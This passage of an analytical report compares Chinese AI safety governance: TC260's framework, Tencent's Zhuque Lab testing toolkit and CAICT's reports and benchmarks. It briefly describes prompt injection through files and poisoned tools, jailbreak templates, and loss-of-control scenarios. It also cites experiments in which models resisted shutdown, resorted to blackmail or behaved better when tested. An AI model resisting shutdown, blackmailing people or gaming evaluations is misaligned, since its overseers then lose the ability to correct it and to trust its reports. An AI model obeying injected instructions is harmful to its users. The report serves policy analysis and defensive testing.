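Version 3.0 followed on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China's cybersecurity week. 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that TC260 brought in research institutes and companies to draft it, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration. Version 3.0 keeps the three classes, and in the preface TC260 explains that AI has moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks. The longest of the three appendices in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes how to manage the risks of agents.

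The framework now treats agents and AI with a physical body, such as robots, as separate risks. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, explained in an interview in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that this is because what an agent does online can have physical effects. Wen also described the framework as guidance that a regulator could use as a yardstick.

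Version 3.0 of TC260's framework may lead to firmer rules. Sheehan and Singer (2025) point out in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that TC260 published a draft plan for technical standards only four months after the first framework. Ten days after version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help write a standard for grading risks. A testing standard for agents could plausibly follow from version 3.0, which would bring TC260 closer to Zhuque Lab's main work.

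### Loss of control

TC260's framework has included loss of control since the first version in 2024, which listed it last among the ethical risks and described an AI system that might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize control from humans. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) quotes similar wording from version 2.0, which adds that a sudden leap in intelligence "cannot be excluded".

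The countermeasures became more specific in 2025. TC260 added the prevention of loss of control to its governing principles and recommended that humans keep the final decision at critical stages. Sheehan and Singer also found a proposal for circuit breakers and "one-click control" in extreme situations. TC260 wrote in the preface to version 3.0 that AI had begun to show signs of improving itself recursively, and that people should watch whether its speed and direction would escape their control.

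Tencent and TC260 both refer to loss of control, but this is weak evidence that they share a concern, because they use the phrase for different dangers. Tencent's "loss-of-control risks" would include a meeting summariser that emailed a stranger without permission. In TC260's sense, the summariser would be out of control only if it did something like copy itself to another server to avoid being switched off. Version 2.0 also uses the phrase for a third danger, that of terrorists gaining knowledge of nuclear, biological or chemical weapons from AI.

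Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of these risks before the latest framework came out, according to AsiaOne's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Two months later, in November 2026, the Communist Party's theory journal Qiushi published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay warning that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints.

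### The risks side by side

The table below extends the earlier list of Tencent's risks with items that matter mainly to TC260. "Tested" means Zhuque Lab has a working test. The last column is based on version 1.0 of the framework and notes later additions.

| Risk | Tencent's documents | Service standard (2025) | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning and backdoors | Old threat matrix; no current test | Regular inspection for backdoors | Included |
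| Model theft | Old threat matrix; no current test | Absent | Included |
| Jailbreaks | Tested | Plain harmful questions only | "Malicious interference and inductions" |
| Prompt injection | Tested | Monitoring of inputs | No separate item in 1.0 |
| Injection through files | Tested | Not mentioned | No separate item in 1.0 |
| Tool poisoning and malicious skills | Tested | Absent | Absent from 1.0; appendix on agents in 3.0 |
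| Privacy leaks | Tested | Included | Included |
| Infrastructure flaws | Tested | Audits of code and frameworks | Included |
| Political content | Tested through CNSafe | Included | Included |
| Commercial violations | Tested through CNSafe and a copyright dataset | Included | Intellectual property and business secrets |
| Bias | Tested | Included | Included |
| Misinformation | Tested | Included | Included |
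| Misuse for weapons or cyberattack | Tested | Absent; warning in 2024 | Included |
| Value misalignment | Defined in the 2024 report | Absent | Value alignment, from 2.0 |
| Deception by the model | Absent | Absent; warning in 2024 | No separate item in 1.0 |
| AI seeking control from humans | Absent | Absent; warning in 2024 | Included |
| Job losses and energy use | Absent | Absent | Included from 2.0 |

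Until June 2026, political content and most commercial violations would have appeared only on TC260's side of this comparison. Neither is among the main risks in Tencent's own documents. A.I.G began to cover both when it added CNSafe, the largest dataset in its collection. A user who runs the whole collection is therefore testing largely for content safety as TC260 defines it, with Tencent's attack methods added.

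Tool poisoning is the clearest case of a risk that Tencent tests and the service standard leaves out. The standard applies to services that generate content for the public, but a poisoned tool can do damage without producing any objectionable content. If a poisoned tool makes the summariser forward the minutes to an outsider, and the summariser then writes a polite, accurate summary, that summary contains none of the 31 risks, so an assessor who read only the summary would pass it.

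It is less clear whether the standard covers injection through files. An uploaded file is part of a model's input, so the monitoring requirement, read strictly, would cover it. But the standard does not mention files or web pages as a route for attack, and the document check would not show whether the monitoring worked on them. In Zhuque Lab's DeepSeek Harness test, an attack with hidden characters worked only through files, so a provider that monitored only what users typed could miss such an attack entirely.

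TC260's framework discusses at length the dangers of a model helping someone make a weapon or break into a computer. None of the 31 risks is devoted to either danger, although the group on prohibited content includes the promotion of terrorism. A.I.G has 216 prompts on the two dangers in two dedicated datasets, so Zhuque Lab offers a test for risks that TC260 recognises but does not require providers of ordinary chatbots to measure.

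### Tencent's part in writing the rules

Tencent is not among the drafting organisations of either version of the service standard, though many of its competitors are. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, Ant Group and iFlytek helped to draft both versions, and DeepSeek and the security company 360 joined for the second. Several universities that work with Tencent are also drafters, including Tsinghua and Zhejiang, which took part in its 2024 report. They could have passed on ideas from that work, but this overlap does not show that they did.

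TC260's January 2026 draft guide to the security of AI applications also doesn't list Tencent among the companies it names. Those companies include Alibaba Cloud, Huawei, Xiaomi, Ant Group and ByteDance's Volcano Engine, but the list ends with "etc.", so Tencent may still have contributed. Sheehan and Singer name Alibaba and Huawei among the companies acknowledged in version 2.0 of the framework, but they don't give a complete list either.

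These documents are a small part of TC260's output, and Tencent may well have contributed to others. Tencent vice-president Zhu Dianjun spoke at a forum on AI governance in Jinan in September 2026. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) reports that version 3.0 was released in the same city that month. The speech shows that Tencent takes part in the public discussion, but not that it helped write the text.

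The best-documented influence is TC260's influence on Tencent's lab, because TC260's list of risks reached A.I.G through CNSafe. This does not show that TC260 asked Tencent to do anything.

Other similarities have simpler explanations. TC260 and Zhuque Lab both began to focus on agents in 2026, but so did much of the industry, as more products began to act on their users' behalf. The lab's DeepSeek Harness test came out in August, only weeks before version 3.0, which was probably too late to influence a document that many organisations had to agree on. The circuit breakers in TC260's 2025 framework resemble the lab's proposed guard, which can stop an agent before it sends an email or moves money. But TC260 proposed its circuit breakers almost a year earlier, and engineers have long built emergency stops into dangerous machines.

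## Comparison with CAICT's reports and tests

CAICT, a state research institute under China's industry ministry, can only invite companies to take its tests, and it cannot make law or order a company to fix a model. TC260, by contrast, can set pass marks for chatbots. But CAICT's experts contribute to policy and legislation, and their articles often set out the ministry's views, according to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a study of Chinese institutions whose work resembles that of the British and American AI safety institutes.

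CAICT has tested AI products since 2018. By March 2024 it had evaluated more than 60 models from over 30 organisations, for ability as well as safety. Several experts consulted for the study said that companies take part largely for commercial reasons, because they can show a good score to customers. CAICT also leads the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), which brings companies and universities together and had more than 500 members in 2021. It published a set of voluntary safety commitments through the alliance in December 2024. CAICT later counted 22 signatories and reported that 18 companies had disclosed what they were doing to keep them.

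### Three ways of sorting risks

In their 2024 report, Alibaba Cloud and CAICT discuss the security of models separately from the use of models for security. When discussing the security of models, they divide a system into four parts and call a risk "important" if it is both likely and damaging.

| Part of the system | Important risks |
|---|---|
| Training data | Illegal collection, illegal or harmful content, poisoning, poor quality, lack of variety |
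| Model | Weak resistance to unusual or hostile input, false statements, bias, decisions that nobody can explain |
| System platform | Flaws in machine-learning frameworks, development tools, system logic and plug-ins |
| Application | Illegal or harmful output, data leaks, malicious use |

About half of these sixteen risks involve an attacker. The platform row is closest to Zhuque Lab's work, because A.I.G checks the same kinds of software for flaws.

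Alibaba Cloud and CAICT recommend giving plug-ins as few permissions as possible and asking the user to approve actions such as deleting emails, partly to limit indirect prompt injection. Tencent's Zhuque Lab gave much the same advice two years later, after its DeepSeek Harness test. Alibaba Cloud and CAICT also suggest adding a reminder to the model's instructions to ignore anything outside its original task. This is probably a weak defence for agents, since a general security policy of this sort gave only limited protection against poisoned skills in Fujinuma and colleagues' tests.

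The other half of the report rates the maturity of models as security tools. It put them at level L4 for answering security questions but at L1, the lowest level, for finding unknown software flaws. The L1 rating is badly out of date, since an automated system from Xuanwu Lab has now found more than 100 flaws in Chrome and Android. A.I.G's four layers do not cover such work, although A.I.G itself uses a model as a security tool when it reads a server's code.

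CAICT's own risk governance report followed in December 2024. It divides risks into inherent and derived. Inherent risks, such as prompt injection and stolen model weights, arise in data, models, software and infrastructure. Derived risks arise when people use AI, and include its misuse for nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. The report sorts derived risks by who is harmed: individuals and organisations, the state and society, or humanity as a whole. TC260's first risk framework had made a similar division three months earlier.

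CAICT also recommends that red teams examine source code and third-party libraries, then test the model with common backdoor triggers. A.I.G does some of the code checks but has no test for backdoors in a model.

The 2025 safety and security governance report, dated January 2026 on its cover, keeps the division between inherent and derived risks. CAICT adds that companies' internal organisation and the lack of cooperation between companies are obstacles to managing these risks. A slide version cites jailbreak research and the OWASP list, which Tencent had also used. In the full report, CAICT gives more attention to what models might do without an attacker. It warns of failures of value alignment and loss of control, and argues that patches and fixed standards cannot contain them.

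Much of CAICT's evidence comes from foreign laboratories. In one experiment, OpenAI's o3 resisted being shut down in 7 of 100 tests, despite being instructed to allow it. In another, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 84% of tests in which it faced being switched off. CAICT also cites research in which some models behaved better when being tested. CAICT suggests misleading a model about whether it is in a test, disguising tests of dangerous abilities as routine tasks, and monitoring the model's reasoning as well as its answers. Zhuque Lab's technical report contains nothing comparable.

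### The AI Safety Benchmark

CAICT and the alliance's safety committee launched the AI Safety Benchmark in April 2024. It started with 400,000 questions in Chinese, covering text, images and video. By December it had more than 500,000 test inputs, about 69 times as many as A.I.G's sixteen datasets had in June 2026.

The questions fall into three groups. "Bottom lines and red lines" covers political and illegal content. Data security covers personal privacy and companies' secrets. Social ethics includes bias, insults, mental health and a category called "AI consciousness".

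That last category is hard to interpret. One part tests for "anti-human inclinations" and another for *quanli suqiu*, which means either appeals for rights or appeals for power, depending on which Chinese characters are used for *quanli*. CAICT's chart used the characters for "rights", but it had two obvious typing errors elsewhere, so this may also be a mistake. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* concludes that "rights" is the likelier meaning, while ChinAI's *Abandoned?*, a 2025 check on three Chinese benchmarks, translates it as "power". In either case, the questions test what a model writes, which is weak evidence about loss of control because a model could write that it wants power without ever trying to get any.

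In the first round, CAICT gave eight models 7,343 questions in twelve categories and calculated two scores:

responsibility score = good answers ÷ all questions

safety score = (good answers + refusals) ÷ all questions

A good answer is accurate and appropriate. Suppose a model gives 5,500 good answers, refuses 1,200 questions and answers the other 643 badly. Its responsibility score, the share of good answers, is 74.9%. Its safety score, which also counts refusals, is 91.2%. The difference, 16.3 points, is its refusal rate. A model that refused everything would score 100% for safety and zero for responsibility. A.I.G's jailbreak test has no second score, so it would not show that such a model is useless.

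CAICT's first round of tests used plain questions. It added prompt injection and jailbreaks in August 2024, and by December it had more than 80 templates for prompt attacks and dozens of attacks that combine text and images. A template can turn any number of questions into attacks, much as A.I.G's operators do. The two organisations use similar methods to test the model itself, although the number of templates is a poor measure of how strong the attacks are.

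### Published results

| Date of test or results | What CAICT tested | What it published |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Eight language models | Anonymous scores |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | Seven language models and nine that also handle images, under attack | Anonymous scores |
| 2025 | How often models make false statements | More than 10% for language models and 30% for those that also handle images or sound |
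| July 2025 | 15 coding models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu | One "controllable" risk, three low, nine medium and two high |

The first eight models had between 6 billion and 72 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Because the scores are anonymous, readers cannot tell whether the larger models were safer or which model would be best for a customer to choose.

Jeffrey Ding corrected his earlier view that the benchmark was narrowing to a test of false statements in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, after he found the July 2025 results for coding models. Eleven of those 15 models were at medium or high risk.

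ChinAI also relates CAICT's finding that attacks raised one Chinese reasoning model's rate of harmful output by 200%. Read literally, this means that the rate tripled:

(rate under attack − ordinary rate) ÷ ordinary rate = 200%

The rate could have risen from 1% to 3% or from 30% to 90%, which would call for very different responses. Ying and colleagues' results for DeepSeek-V3 are more useful because they include the actual rates with and without jailbreaks.

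In a joint test of DeepSeek-R1, CAICT and Ant Group found that 6% of the model's reasoning involved sensitive subjects, which they called a new kind of content safety risk. A guardrail that checks only the final answer would miss this content, which matters if a product shows the reasoning to users. The same CAICT report describes a flaw, found at Peking University, that made R1 reason without stopping. An attacker could presumably use it to waste a company's computing power, a danger also on the OWASP list.

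### The 2026 round and A.I.G's layers

CAICT expanded its assessments to five categories in 2026. Companies registered, and CAICT planned to test their products in June and July, then issue certificates and publish the results. The table matches one example from each category with Tencent's closest work.

| CAICT category | Example of a test | Closest work at Tencent |
|---|---|---|
| Internal | Security of coding models | A.I.G's model layer; Chen's study of invented software components |
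| Platform | Trustworthiness of platforms for developing models | A.I.G's infrastructure layer; flaws found in vLLM and LLaMA Factory |
| Application | Security of AI smartphones | Xuanwu Lab's 2023 scheme for protecting privacy on a user's device |
| AI-empowered | Automated security tests by agents | A.I.G's own testing agents; Xuanwu Lab's automated search for flaws |
| Infrastructure | "AI coding autonomy rate" | Unclear |

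CAICT's platform category best matches A.I.G's infrastructure scan. CAICT's infrastructure category may cover something else. In Chinese technology policy, "autonomy" (自主) often means independence from outside suppliers, so the test may measure how much of its code a company wrote itself. A product built entirely from foreign software could show no known flaws in A.I.G's scan and still do badly on such a test.

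CAICT's reports match A.I.G's infrastructure layer more clearly. The 2025 report describes how Ollama, a program for running models, left a network port open without requiring a password when people used it to run DeepSeek. Strangers could then reach the model and anything it could access. A.I.G's infrastructure scan looks for open servers like these.

### Agents

CAICT has also started to address agents. On 10 June 2026, it and the state news site 新华网 published a guide, written with other organisations, to grading the security of assistant agents. The guide has five levels, from basic compliance at L1 to layered defences against persistent, skilled attackers at L5. The names of the upper levels, such as "collaborative" for L4, describe how independently an agent works, while the requirements describe its defences, so a buyer could easily confuse the two.

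The guide covers an agent's work from input to action. For the meeting summariser, this would mean resisting instructions hidden in the minutes, keeping users' sessions separate, limiting which tools the model can call, running commands in a sandbox and asking a person to approve dangerous actions. Zhuque Lab arrived at a similar list by tracing tainted content from where it enters a system to where it can cause harm.

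The guide requires protection for an agent's memory, which Zhuque Lab's DeepSeek Harness test did not cover. It also requires agents that work together to verify each other's identity, whereas the lab's tests deal with one agent at a time. For agents used by government, the guide requires a review of their output for ideological safety, which is closer to TC260's list of prohibited content than to Tencent's work on agents.

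An assessor can check an agent against the guide by reading documents, inspecting settings and attacking the system. How informative a grade is depends on how much the assessor relied on each method. An assessor learns more by planting a dangerous instruction in a file and seeing whether the agent asks for approval than by reading that dangerous actions need approval.

In July 2026 the Chinese AI company Unisound announced that its agent for businesses had passed CAICT's first security assessment of such products. The announcement mentions audit records and a sandbox but gives no score or attack success rate. The 2.5% rate of unwanted actions that Zhuque Lab reported for an agent is far more informative, even though it comes from a company testing a competitor's product.

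### Where each goes further

| Risk | A.I.G | CAICT's reports | CAICT's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure flaws | Infrastructure layer | Included | Platform category |
| Faulty or malicious tools | Tool layer | Included | Agent assessment |
| Prompt injection | Tool and behaviour layers | Included | Added in August 2024 |
| Jailbreaks | Model layer | Included | Added in August 2024 |
| Prohibited content and bias | Model layer | Included | First round |
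| Weapons | Model layer | Included | Dangerous chemicals, first round |
| False answers to honest questions | Absent | Included | Measured in 2025 |
| Poisoning and backdoors | Absent | Included, with advice on testing | Not in the first round |
| Deception and resistance to shutdown | Absent | Included in 2025 | "Anti-human" statements only |
| Emotional dependence and job losses | Absent | Included | Psychological pressure, first round |

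CAICT's clearest advantage is that it measures false statements. A.I.G's misinformation prompts test whether a user can make a model write something false. CAICT checks answers to ordinary questions against reliable sources. It also checks whether an answer contradicts what the user supplied, which would catch a meeting summariser that invented a decision even though nobody had attacked it.

CAICT's lead over Tencent on deception is smaller than it appears from CAICT's reports. The examples and methods in them come from other laboratories, and the published benchmark results do not include a rate for deception or resistance to shutdown. So far, there is much stronger evidence that CAICT recognises these dangers than that it can test Chinese models for them.

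Zhuque Lab's work is more open and detailed than CAICT's. A company can run A.I.G on its own model, see which attacks worked and repeat them after a fix. The lab also published attack success rates for DeepSeek Harness by method and file type. Outsiders cannot check an anonymous score by repeating the test, because they do not know which model to test.

### Tencent's part in CAICT's work

CAICT's 2024 report with Alibaba Cloud lists Tencent in its closing note as a participating organisation, along with Baidu, 360 and Ant Group, but Alibaba Cloud and CAICT's security institute wrote the core chapters. In the preface to its 2025 report, CAICT thanks Tencent and eleven other organisations for guidance, support or help. These credits are good evidence that Tencent cooperated with CAICT, but neither describes what Tencent did, so they are not evidence that it supplied attacks or test questions.

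*Chinese AISI Counterparts* lists Tencent as a member of a safety evaluation working group led by Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research institute. The group is separate from CAICT's alliance and is part of an association managed by China's internet regulator.

Tencent's Hunyuan model was not among the eight models in the first round of the AI Safety Benchmark or the 15 coding models tested in July 2025. It may have taken part in another round, but because the scores are anonymous, readers could not tell how it did. They therefore cannot use CAICT's published results to check the low rates of unsafe answers that Ying and colleagues found for Hunyuan in early 2025.

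### Companies that help to write the tests

CAICT runs its benchmark with an alliance of companies, some of which make the models it tests. These companies could steer the benchmark towards attacks they already know how to stop, or they might learn enough about the questions to train for them. CAICT can make such training harder by drawing new questions for each round from a collection of 500,000 inputs, but only if the companies have not seen the collection.

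The 2026 guide to assistant agents shows how a contributor's interests can enter such a document. It stresses that agents need an authoritative source of knowledge to prevent false or improper answers. 新华网, one of its two leading publishers, recommends its parent agency's news archive as such a source and plans to promote the guide using its own data service. Agents may well need reliable sources, but the argument would be more convincing from a publisher with no product to offer.

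Testers who know only published attacks will miss new ones. Zhuque Lab's findings about hidden characters and faked completion, for example, would help a state institute write a test for agents. In its 2025 report, CAICT complains that companies contribute too little to shared tests, leaving institutions with different methods and results that nobody can compare. In July 2026, Wei Kai, the head of CAICT's AI institute, described assessment as a "compass" for the technology and a basis for governing it, 新华网 reported.

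CAICT could use companies' knowledge and still limit their advantage. Suppose a company supplies 400 of a test's 1,000 attacks. Its model stops all 400, along with 480 of the other 600:

(400 + 480) ÷ 1,000 = 88%

A competitor that supplied no attacks stops 80% of every group of attacks and scores 80%. If CAICT left out the first company's attacks, both companies would score 80%. CAICT could make this correction without naming anyone, as long as it recorded who supplied each attack.

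The correction would not help if a company withheld attacks that defeat its own model, because those attacks would be missing from the test. Some attacks would therefore have to come from people with no model to protect. A public competition like the one Dziemian and colleagues studied is one way to collect such attacks, because the organisers do not have to rely on companies to reveal their own models' weaknesses.
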